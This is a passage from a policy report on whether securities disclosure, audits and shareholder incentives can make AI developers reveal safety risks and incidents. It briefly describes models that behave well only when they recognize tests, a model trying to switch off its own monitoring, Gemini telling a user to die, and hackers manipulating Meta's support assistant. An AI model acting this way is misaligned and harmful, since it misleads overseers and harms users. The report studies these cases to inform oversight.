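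The government's mine safety agency had published the same records on its website since 2000. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore isolate the effect of moving already public facts into filings. Using data from 2002 to 2013, they compared mines owned by 151 listed companies with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC, and measured how the gap between the two groups changed once the rule took effect. If injuries had fallen by 5% at the other mines and 18% at the listed companies' mines, for example, they would have attributed the 13-point difference to the rule.

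| Outcome at listed companies' mines, relative to other mines | Change |
|---|---|
| Safety citations per hour of inspection | −11% |
| Injuries causing at least a week's absence, permanent disability or death | −13% |
| Coal mined per hour of work | −7.1% |

These mines averaged 1.45 such injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A 13% reduction means roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 workers. The cost came from slower production. Christensen and colleagues assumed that labor accounts for about 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, so a 7.1% fall in output per hour costs about 0.9% of revenue.

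Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, also fell, which suggests that inspectors were not just going easier on listed companies once a serious citation had to appear in a filing. It is also hard to hide an injury that keeps a miner at home for a week. To test whether public anger after the explosion had put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones, the researchers looked at a 2006 safety law that followed another mining disaster and applied to every mine. They found that the two groups had responded to it in much the same way. The published version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), reached the same conclusions.

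It is less clear that investors caused the improvement. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after a danger 8-K, and by about 2% after a company's first one. Prices had barely moved when the same kind of order appeared only on the agency's website. But the 0.41% result is statistically weak, and *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen et al., 2020) found no market reaction to coal companies' mandatory safety disclosures. Managers may have acted for other reasons. They had to certify the filings every quarter, which brought the safety record to their attention, and some may have been embarrassed by it.

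AI has no equivalent of the mine safety agency, whose inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year and wrote the citations that companies then reported. The mining result therefore supports rules that require companies to report outsiders' findings more than rules that let developers describe their own safety work. It also suggests an easy first step of requiring developers to include in their 10-Ks the test results they already publish in system cards.

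### The SEC's rule on cyberattacks

Strauss and colleagues model their AI item on a rule about cyberattacks that the SEC adopted in July 2023. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that a company must file under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that an attack is material, and must describe the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. Because the deadline runs from the decision, a company that takes three weeks to decide can report almost a month after the attack, although the SEC says companies may not simply wait for their investigations to end. Companies must also describe in their 10-K how they manage cyber risk.

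Few companies have filed mandatory reports under the rule. The law firm Debevoise counted 29 that had filed under Item 1.05 by May 2026, almost two and a half years after the rule took effect, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Fifty had reported attacks voluntarily under Item 8.01, the catch-all item. Five companies had used both items, so the total was 74 companies out of roughly 6,000. Debevoise had already counted 26 mandatory filers by February 2025, according to *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), so only about three more companies filed mandatory reports in the next 15 months.

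In May 2024, a senior SEC official asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for attacks they had judged material. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a clear shift to the voluntary item afterwards. Few of the attacks reported voluntarily were later found to be material. For instance, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, Upbound Group reported incidents in 2026 that it called "not material" and promised to reassess if the facts changed.

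Nobody seems to have measured how many of these reports helped an investor. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found that recent filings, particularly the mandatory ones, gave more detail about the affected systems and stolen data. Strauss and colleagues think the rule has worked, because companies now report attacks faster and in a more comparable way. That may be true of the attacks they report, but by May 2026 the SEC had not penalized any company specifically for a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, so companies have had little reason to fear a penalty for deciding that an attack was immaterial.

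The mining rule produced far more reports for its size. In about four years, 151 mine owners filed 206 danger 8-Ks, compared with 29 mandatory cyber filers among some 6,000 companies. This is partly because inspectors issue danger orders fairly often, while cyberattacks that could move a large company's share price are rare. But a hacked company also decides for itself whether an attack is material enough to report, and a mine owner who receives a danger order has no such choice. An AI item that depended on materiality would give developers the same discretion as hacked companies. A stricter version could list events that always require a report, such as a model breaking into an outside computer or a company releasing a model that had failed one of its own safety tests.

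### Objections and replies

Safety auditors have no agreed standard to check companies against, as financial auditors do with Generally Accepted Accounting Principles. The AI Disclosures Project, which Strauss and O'Reilly lead, hopes to develop "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", but these don't exist yet. Auditors can still establish many useful facts without an overall measure of safety, such as whether a company tested the version it released, or how often its models got into systems they should not have reached. This would help investors check claims about tests and safeguards, but not a company's overall judgement that risk is low. A developer could pass every audit of its controls even if its models recognized the tests and behaved well only during them.

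Disclosure could also help attackers or rivals. The cyber rule deals with this partly by allowing delays, as Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* notes. The US Attorney General must first find that immediate disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. Companies may also leave out technical details whose disclosure would hamper their response. Audits offer more protection, because the auditor can read confidential records and publish only the conclusion. The imaginary statement above would not help a hacker, but a statement that a filter fails to stop requests for help with a particular weapon would be dangerous until the company fixed the filter, so investors might have to wait for it.

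Small companies would find new rules the hardest to afford. This is a bigger problem for Strauss and colleagues' plan than for Zhang's, because theirs covers any listed company that uses AI in an important way, while Zhang's covers the leading developers. A size threshold would solve most of it. Under the SEC's proposal on financial audits, only 19.2% of companies would count as large, but they hold 93.5% of the market value of publicly traded shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. For a large developer, the auditor's fee would hardly matter. Even a $50 million audit would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's computing and cloud costs for 2025. If mining is a guide, the larger burden would be slower work, which for a developer means releasing models later than its rivals.

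Companies may also learn to meet the disclosure requirements without becoming safer, much as they responded to the SEC's 2011 guidance on cyber risk with generic warnings. An AI developer could train its models to pass the specific tests that the rules name. Inspectors can adapt too. Christensen and colleagues cite research which found that once customers could see restaurants' hygiene grades, inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the cutoff for a better grade.

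The mines provide the best reply, because injuries there fell along with citations. Allmendinger and colleagues also point to AI providers that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. In both cases, outsiders had the advantage of deciding what to look for. Safety auditors could keep that advantage by changing some of their tests each year without warning.

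The most immediate obstacle is legal. In March 2024 the SEC adopted climate disclosure rules that would have required many larger companies to get outside assurance of their greenhouse gas figures. It suspended the rules a month later because of lawsuits, and in May 2026 it proposed to rescind them. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* reports that the agency now believes it never had the authority to adopt them. Atkins said that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior" (SEC, 2026). Changing how developers behave is a large part of what Zhang wants from safety audits. The mining rule was also meant to change companies' behavior, but Congress had required that rule by law. Supporters of audited AI disclosure would probably need Congress to do the same.

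## The case that investors are the wrong judges of AI safety

Audited disclosure would tell shareholders more about a developer's models, but it might do little to protect the public. Shareholders want to know how much an accident would reduce the value of their shares, which is different from how much it would harm other people. An investor who knew everything about a company's models could therefore still have good financial reasons to buy its shares, even if the company endangers other people.

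### What shareholders can lose

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose no more than the value of their shares. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 5% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of harm. If the accident happens, compensation claims bankrupt the company and its shareholders lose $1.5 trillion. Their expected loss is 5% of that, or $75 billion, while society's expected loss is $500 billion.

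The table shows how the two losses change with the size of the accident, assuming the chance of an accident stays at 5% and the company pays for as much of the harm as it can.

| Harm done by the accident | Shareholders' expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| $10 trillion | $75 billion | $500 billion |
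| $100 trillion | $75 billion | $5 trillion |

Once the harm exceeds the company's value, shareholders have no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. Suppose a safeguard costing $50 billion would halve the chance of the $10 trillion accident. It would save society an expected $250 billion but save shareholders only $37.5 billion, so shareholders would be better off without it. Better disclosure would not change this, because in this example they already know the odds.

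Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a Volkswagen recall over faulty brakes. Bad brakes endanger drivers, who might pay more for a safer car, but they also endanger pedestrians, who have no part in the sale. Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on protecting people who are not their customers.

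The gap between the harm to the public and the loss to shareholders is widest when the harm is death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. For roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. By comparison, shareholders facing a 1% chance of losing a $1.5 trillion company lose an expected $15 billion.

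Shareholders would also die in such a catastrophe and would presumably pay a lot to prevent it. But selling their shares would not make them any safer, so the share price need not reflect how much preventing it is worth to them.

### Why extinction barely affects share prices

An investor who fears a recession can sell shares and buy government bonds, but no investment protects against extinction. According to the Substack newsletter thezvi, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and its bonds "perform identically".

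Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, derive this from a standard pricing formula:

V(Y) = E(M × Y)

Here V(Y) is today's price of an asset, Y is what it will pay, E means the average over all possible futures, and M is the value investors place today on a dollar in each of those futures. M is high in hard times, when people badly need the money, and low in good times. After extinction it is zero, because nobody is left to spend anything. The relative price of two assets, A and B, therefore depends only on futures in which M is above zero:

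V(A) / V(B) = E(M × A | M > 0) / E(M × B | M > 0)

The risk of human extinction lowers share and bond prices by the same proportion. For example, suppose that with no risk of extinction a share costs $190, and a bond that pays $100 next year costs $95. If investors come to believe there is a 20% chance of extinction within the year, and nothing else changes, the share falls to $152 and the bond to $76. The share still costs as much as two bonds, so investors have no reason to swap one for the other. For the same reason, extinction risk doesn't make a careful developer's shares more attractive than a careless one's.

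The interest rate does change, however. A buyer who pays $76 for the bond earns about 32% if the world survives, compared with about 5% before. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore propose looking for fear of extinction in real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who doubt they will be alive in 20 years have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. The simplest version of their model is:

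r = ρ + g/σ

In this formula, r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move their spending from one year to another. ρ measures their impatience and rises with the risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, g is 1% and σ is 1, the interest rate is 2%. Adding a 5% annual risk of extinction raises it to about 7%. But an AI boom also raises the interest rate, because people who expect to be much richer have less need to save. Without that extinction risk, if consumption grew by 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

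A rise in interest rates could mean that investors expect extinction or that they expect enormous wealth. It also could not show which developer they were worried about, since all companies borrow in the same economy.

Some evidence suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research in Malawi, where people began to save more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. The evidence on saving under the threat of nuclear war is mixed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a related limit to their argument. Growth may not raise interest rates if AI creates new goods that people badly want, though a risk of extinction still would.

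Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields (the annual returns buyers earn at current prices) fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower about six weeks later. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

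This is the opposite of what the theory predicts if the releases made investors expect either a boom or extinction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up study, calls the result a puzzle. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release corresponded to a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or of about 0.1 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that an extra dollar is worth nothing. It would be odd for faster AI progress to make investors less afraid of extinction, and the researchers discuss other explanations. For example, AI may enrich people who save much of their income and put it into bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

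Investors do seem to take AI seriously, then, but nobody can yet work out from bond prices how likely they think extinction is.

### Disasters that investors survive

Share prices are more informative about disasters that leave investors alive and some companies intact. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, shares fell further at companies whose headquarters were more exposed to Soviet missiles. Investors could similarly bid down the shares of a developer they thought likely to cause an accident that would ruin the company but not the economy.

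However, some dangers can push AI share prices up. AI shares may be a hedge for people who could lose their jobs to AI, meaning an investment that pays off when their other income falls. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this mathematically. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper. In the model, a sudden leap in AI makes the economy 50% larger but cuts a typical household's consumption by 25%. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by a fifth. Households want to own AI shares in case this happens. If the chance of it is 1% a year, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

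The premium shrinks if some of these leaps cause extinction, because investors can't benefit from a hedge if they are dead. Chen's model does not prove that people buy AI shares as a hedge, but it does make a high share price poor evidence that investors think AI is safe.

### Reporting harm to others

US securities law uses financial materiality, so companies have to report harm to other people only if it matters to investors. The European Union uses double materiality, under which a company must also report its important effects on people and the environment, even if they never cost it anything. Suppose a chatbot makes some teenagers more anxious, but nobody sues or stops using it. A US company could probably leave this out of its filings, but a company under the European rules would have to report it if the effect was serious enough.

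The EU has kept this principle but now applies it to fewer companies. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a 2026 directive limits the rules to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, with separate thresholds for groups based elsewhere. On July 3, 2026, the European Commission adopted simpler reporting standards that keep double materiality but require fewer data points, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*. The law firm Linklaters says companies must use them for financial years starting in 2027 or later, so most of the first reports will appear in 2028.

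The standards cover environmental, social and governance topics in general, so an AI developer would still have to judge for itself whether a small chance of a catastrophe was an important effect on people. If it reported the danger, regulators, customers and journalists could use the information. Shareholders would know more about harm to others, but they would have no new financial reason to prevent it.

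### Lawsuits and regulation

One reply is that courts and regulators make a company pay for harming others, so its investors have to take that harm into account. This works when the company can afford to pay and victims can show it was responsible. Anthropic, for instance, settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion, about 0.1% of its value when it listed.

Liability works less well when victims can't trace the harm to a particular developer. If courts made the developer pay in only one case out of five, shareholders' expected loss from the $1 trillion accident in the table would fall from $50 billion to $10 billion, while society's would still be $50 billion. Lawsuits also cannot recover more than the company and its insurers have, and Anthropic has warned that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

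Regulators, unlike courts, can act before anyone gets hurt. If the law required the $50 billion safeguard, the company would have to pay for it whatever its shareholders wanted. Askell and colleagues report that Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition partly because, without regulation, companies may not find safeguards worth their cost. But regulators would then decide which safeguards are worth having, and investors would only have to estimate the cost of complying.

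### Funds that own the whole market

Many pension funds and index funds own shares in almost every listed company, so they lose money when one company harms the others. After compensation, $4 trillion of the accident's $10 trillion of harm falls on listed companies other than the developer. A fund that owns 5% of every listed company, including the $1.5 trillion developer, would lose 5% of the combined $5.5 trillion, or $275 billion, if the accident happened. At a 5% chance, its expected loss is about $13.8 billion.

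The $50 billion safeguard would save this fund about $6.9 billion and cost it $2.5 billion, so the fund would want the developer to go ahead. An investor with 5% of the developer and no other shares would bear the same cost but save only $1.9 billion, so it would oppose the safeguard. The fund also has less reason to favor a race between developers, because if it owns both Alphabet and Anthropic, it gains little when one takes customers from the other.

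But another $4.5 trillion of the harm falls outside the stock market, for example on workers and homeowners, and the fund bears none of it. If the safeguard cost $200 billion, the fund would oppose it because it would pay $10 billion to save $6.9 billion, even though society would save $250 billion.

Company directors also don't have to do what is best for such a fund. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors in October 2022. *Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes his claim that the directors had ignored the effects of Meta's business on its shareholders' other investments. Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares by June 2023, which supports his view that Meta's shareholders tend to have other investments.

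The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the most important US company cases, dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), ruling that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. A company can write a different duty into its charter. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) agrees that boards don't have to protect shareholders' other investments, but raises the concern that the ruling's broad wording casts doubt on whether they may choose to. Funds can still press a company to be more careful, though founders with a majority of the votes, like Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, can refuse.

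### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic's directors have more freedom to put safety ahead of profit than the directors of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which are ordinary corporations. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

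The first Delaware ruling on these duties came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. A private public benefit corporation had raised money on terms that would increase two investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the case. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that directors meet their duty to balance the three interests if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve.

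This protects directors who delay a profitable model because they think it is dangerous, but it gives much the same protection to directors who consider the danger carefully and release the model anyway. The people at risk can't challenge that decision as a breach of the directors' duty to balance. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can bring such a case, and they may well prefer the release.

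Companies also have wide leeway in measuring their own public benefit, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told the outlet that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Other listed public benefit corporations, such as the glasses seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, offer little guidance because they are much smaller.

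According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an independent trust will elect a majority of Anthropic's board, and the company's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain other matters. This reduces the pressure investors can put on the company, but the public must then rely on the judgement of the trustees and founders.

In a Harvard Law paper described by Fortune (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter found only three for-profit companies that gave guardians of their mission the power to override investors. The arrangement failed at Ben & Jerry's and broke down once at OpenAI. The third company is Anthropic.

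## Whether filings report what has gone wrong

We would expect companies to tell investors when their AI has done serious harm if existing law is enough, and to leave out harm to people other than investors in particular if investors are the wrong judges. Five research teams have examined what companies disclose, and two of them compared filings with public records of AI failures.

### General and specific warnings

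Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, collected more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. They searched the text for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and found about 50,700 sentences on AI. When they checked 385 of the matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. The 2024 figure is well below the 72% that Allmendinger and colleagues give for the S&P 500 in 2025, partly because it covers thousands of smaller companies. About a quarter of all companies warned of AI risks in 2024 without mentioning AI in the description of their business.

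A warning is specific if it names a system, a failure or a cost, as in "our loan model wrongly rejected 4,000 applicants in March", so that a reader can check it later. General warnings such as "our AI may produce inaccurate results" are boilerplate.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 risk sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology companies. Most of the sentences concerned new laws, lawsuits and competition, and none of the companies mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. The large technology companies tended to blame possible harm to society on other people's misuse of their products. Meta, for example, warned that it may lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with its AI. Some companies were more candid about the technology. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, admitted that neither its sponsor nor the businesses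 it invests in can "fully validate" how AI turns inputs into outputs.

The researchers describe many of the warnings as boilerplate, but they did not measure how many. They based this judgement on reading 50 companies' filings, so the share of warnings that are boilerplate at the other 7,000 is unknown. A count of warnings also can't show whether anything had gone wrong at the companies that wrote them.

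### Tracing 307 incidents

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, started from the failures instead. They took the 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI that relies on media reports. They excluded incidents that involved private or foreign companies, or that they could not confidently match to any company, which left 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's 8-Ks, 10-Ks and 10-Qs from the following 12 months and recorded the most informative passage.

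| Most informative passage in the company's filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Reported a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence, but did not clearly describe the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Discussed the same kind of technology or harm in general terms | 278 | 90.6% |
| No related passage | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general passages were often only loosely related to the incident. A passage qualified if it named either the type of technology or the type of harm, and only 84 of the 278 named both. For example, if a car's driver-assistance system injured a pedestrian, a warning that the company's factory robots might injure workers would have counted, because both involve physical safety.

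Of the seven incidents that reached investors in a recognizable form, three came from General Motors, two from Meta, and one each from Tesla and Zillow. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring charge at Cruise, its self-driving car business. Most of the others appeared because of lawsuits or investigations. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content, or the 57 involving errors by generative AI, was among the seven.

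So an incident seems to reach a filing when it costs the company a lot of money or ends up in a legal process, which is roughly what the materiality test should produce. But there are only seven cases, and three of them counted only because the filing mentioned a legal consequence, so the legal part of the pattern is partly circular.

The numbers are also too small to show whether companies are more likely to disclose worse incidents. Companies disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents (4.8%) and four of the 215 with limited harm (1.9%). The study would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the disclosure rate for severe incidents had been about 13% or higher.

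The main result is much firmer. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla took 40 of the incidents that they had found mentioned only in general terms or not at all, read every relevant filing in full, and found no missed disclosures. A sample of 40 can't rule out a miss rate of about 7%. But even if they had missed disclosures for 7% of the remaining 300 incidents, companies would have disclosed only about 28 of the 307, or 9%. A second reader disagreed with their classification of all three legal cases, which could reduce the number of disclosed incidents from seven to five.

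Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for more than three-quarters of the incidents, but this concentration doesn't explain the result either. After the researchers removed the five companies with the most incidents, more than 92% of the remaining 53 still lacked a recognizable disclosure.

### Warnings before and after an incident

Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether companies had warned investors about a kind of harm before an incident of that kind occurred. They combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 incidents since 2016. Of these, 1,901 involved a company with suitable SEC filings both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk. A human who labelled samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages mostly agreed with the models.

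| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and in its next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

About half of the incidents thus had a matching warning, whereas Chincholikar and Chawla found that filings described 1.3% of incidents. The two results are consistent, because a company can warn of a type of harm without mentioning a case of it. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, which is close to Chincholikar and Chawla's figure.

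Whether filings covered a type of risk depended heavily on who was harmed. They covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as malfunctions, false answers and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as political disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or after.

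Companies' warnings match more system failures than harms to society, and this doesn't seem to be just because companies write more about system failures. To estimate how many warnings would match by chance, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society would have had a matching warning beforehand. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. Companies seem to leave out harm to society for another reason, most likely because it rarely costs them money. This supports the view that investor disclosure is a poor way to protect the public.

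Companies also differ widely. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because its filings describe crashes involving driver assistance. The figure was 44% at Alphabet and 41% at Meta. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because each incident was small compared with the company's whole business.

The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, companies don't seem to have added these warnings because of their own failures. The researchers counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a new type of AI risk. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Investors therefore can't infer from a new warning in a 10-K that the company has had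 such an incident.

Incidents don't change the warnings much either. Of the 845 incidents with a warning both before and after, 45% left the wording as it was, and another 44% led to edits that added nothing about the risk. Only 23 led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved.

The study matches incidents to filings by type of risk, which favors companies. When the researchers compared a sample of 94 matched incidents with the filings, the warning described the right kind of harm in 89. But in 43 of those 89, the warning was about the company's AI in general or a different system.

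### From a news report to a 10-K

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for help with homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini replied that the student was "a burden on society" and asked them to die. The student told CBS News they were deeply shaken.

An investor who saw the news could have opened Alphabet's most recent 10-K, filed that January. In it, Alphabet said its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination" and several other problems, including defamation and breaches of privacy. It also said it might not be able to find or fix every problem with its AI in advance.

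Alphabet filed its next 10-K on February 5, 2025, 12 weeks after the incident. The only change to the sentence about harmful content was a new item in its list, "violation of rights of publicity", which was unrelated to the threatening message. In that passage, Alphabet did not mention the student, say how often Gemini produced such replies, or explain what Google had done to prevent another.

Allmendinger and colleagues count this incident as covered because Alphabet had warned of harmful content. By Chincholikar and Chawla's standard, the same warning would be general language. It names six of the 24 types of risk, so Alphabet could leave it unchanged through many kinds of failure.

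The message probably wasn't material to a company of Alphabet's size. But an investor might reasonably have wanted to know whether Gemini threatened one user in a billion or one in ten thousand, because the higher rate would suggest that its safeguards didn't work. The 10-K passage contained no information about the rate.

Sometimes the wording does change in a way that a careful reader might notice. On April 17, 2026, hackers began persuading Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses the hackers controlled. They took over accounts belonging to the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House, among others. Meta had warned in its January 10-K that its AI projects "may introduce" weaknesses it had not fully fixed. In its 10-Q of April 30, it said that they "have introduced" such weaknesses. Meta thus admitted that the weaknesses existed,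 but not that anyone had exploited them. The filing came only 13 days after the attack began, so Meta might not have known about it yet, and the edit may have been a coincidence.

### What companies announce on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety, even though an investor might expect to find bad news sooner in 8-Ks than in annual reports. A language model rated the tone of the 7,440 with enough text as positive in 66.6% of cases, negative in 18.4% and neutral in 15.1%. The largest technology companies filed few of these 8-Ks. Amazon filed 14, Meta 12 and Microsoft 10.

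The positive tone is weak evidence that companies hide bad news. Companies have to report major agreements on Form 8-K, so an industry that signs many deals will produce many positive filings even if it also reports every accident. Strauss and colleagues had no list of accidents to compare the filings with. Still, Allmendinger and colleagues also found little about risk in these forms. Only 231 of the 9,974 passages about AI in 8-Ks and the equivalent form for foreign companies named a type of AI harm.

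### Risks missing from other company documents

Companies might discuss AI risks outside their SEC filings, so *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of documents, including annual reports, sustainability reports and AI policies. It examines 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900.

They found that 32 of the top 100 companies did not acknowledge any AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 did not, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. For this estimate, they counted each randomly chosen company nine times because it stands for nine companies of similar rank.

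Of the 13 companies in the top 100 that build general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two acknowledged misalignment, where an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. Across all 100 companies, four acknowledged that AI might develop dangerous capabilities, and none acknowledged that a race between developers could lead to unsafe releases.

Saeri and colleagues compared these results with ratings of the same risks by 272 experts on AI risk, collected over three rounds of a survey. Companies were no more likely to acknowledge the risks that the experts considered most severe than other risks. The experts ranked dangerous capabilities and competition between developers among the most severe.

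The figure for misalignment probably understates how much developers disclose. The researchers left out documents about individual models, such as system cards, where a developer is most likely to discuss a model that misbehaves in tests. They also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public shareholders when the sample was chosen. Still, the study shows that an investor who reads a developer's corporate documents but not its system cards will usually learn nothing about misalignment. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers state that the bank did not influence the results.

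### What incident databases miss

Both studies that trace incidents can include only failures that somebody made public. Journalists write more about large companies and companies in English-speaking countries, so the databases cover those companies more too. Failures that a company discovers and fixes privately rarely appear in the databases.

The US government has no central record of AI incidents that could fill the gap. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) contrasts this with aviation accidents and medical device failures, which federal agencies already track. The Future Society, a nonprofit, has called for a national database where AI companies could report incidents. An article from the AI Incident Database also compares AI with aviation, and attributes the safety of air travel to the industry's commitment to learn from every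 failure. But it points out that AI incidents vary far more than plane crashes. They range from a chatbot possibly encouraging a suicide to a face-swapping tool fooling a bank's security check.

This variety makes the totals hard to interpret. A fatal crash and a misleading picture in a search result each count as one incident. In the study by Chincholikar and Chawla, Alphabet had 86 incidents and Microsoft had 35, but that doesn't show that Microsoft's AI is safer, because Alphabet may have more users or attract more reporters. In 22 of the 307 cases, the company had only hosted somebody else's content or had an even weaker connection to the harm.

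The databases also cover many developers that the studies could not. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. The records link OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic's prospectus came out too late for either study to include it.

The failures that would most help an investor judge a safety claim may never reach an incident database. If a model tries to switch off its own monitoring in a private test, for example, nobody outside the company is harmed, so there is no incident to record.

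### Whether companies had good reason to stay silent

A company could give three good reasons for leaving most of these incidents out of its filings.

The first is the size of the companies. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, and all five are very large. For a company with an annual profit of $100 billion, a $20 million settlement over a faulty chatbot would be 0.02% of that profit. Few investors would change their minds about the shares because of it, and a filing that listed every such case would be harder to use. The Zillow and Cruise cases suggest that companies do report AI failures when the cost is large.

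The company could also point out that the incident was already public. Every incident in these studies, including Gemini's threatening message, was in the news or some other public source, so a filing might have added little to the total mix of information.

Finally, a company may lawfully omit information even when it matters. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that, under a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, private shareholders can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, even if Regulation S-K required the company to disclose the information. The SEC can still enforce the requirement. A company takes a greater legal risk if it describes a danger that has already happened as merely possible. Neither study accuses any company of breaking the law.

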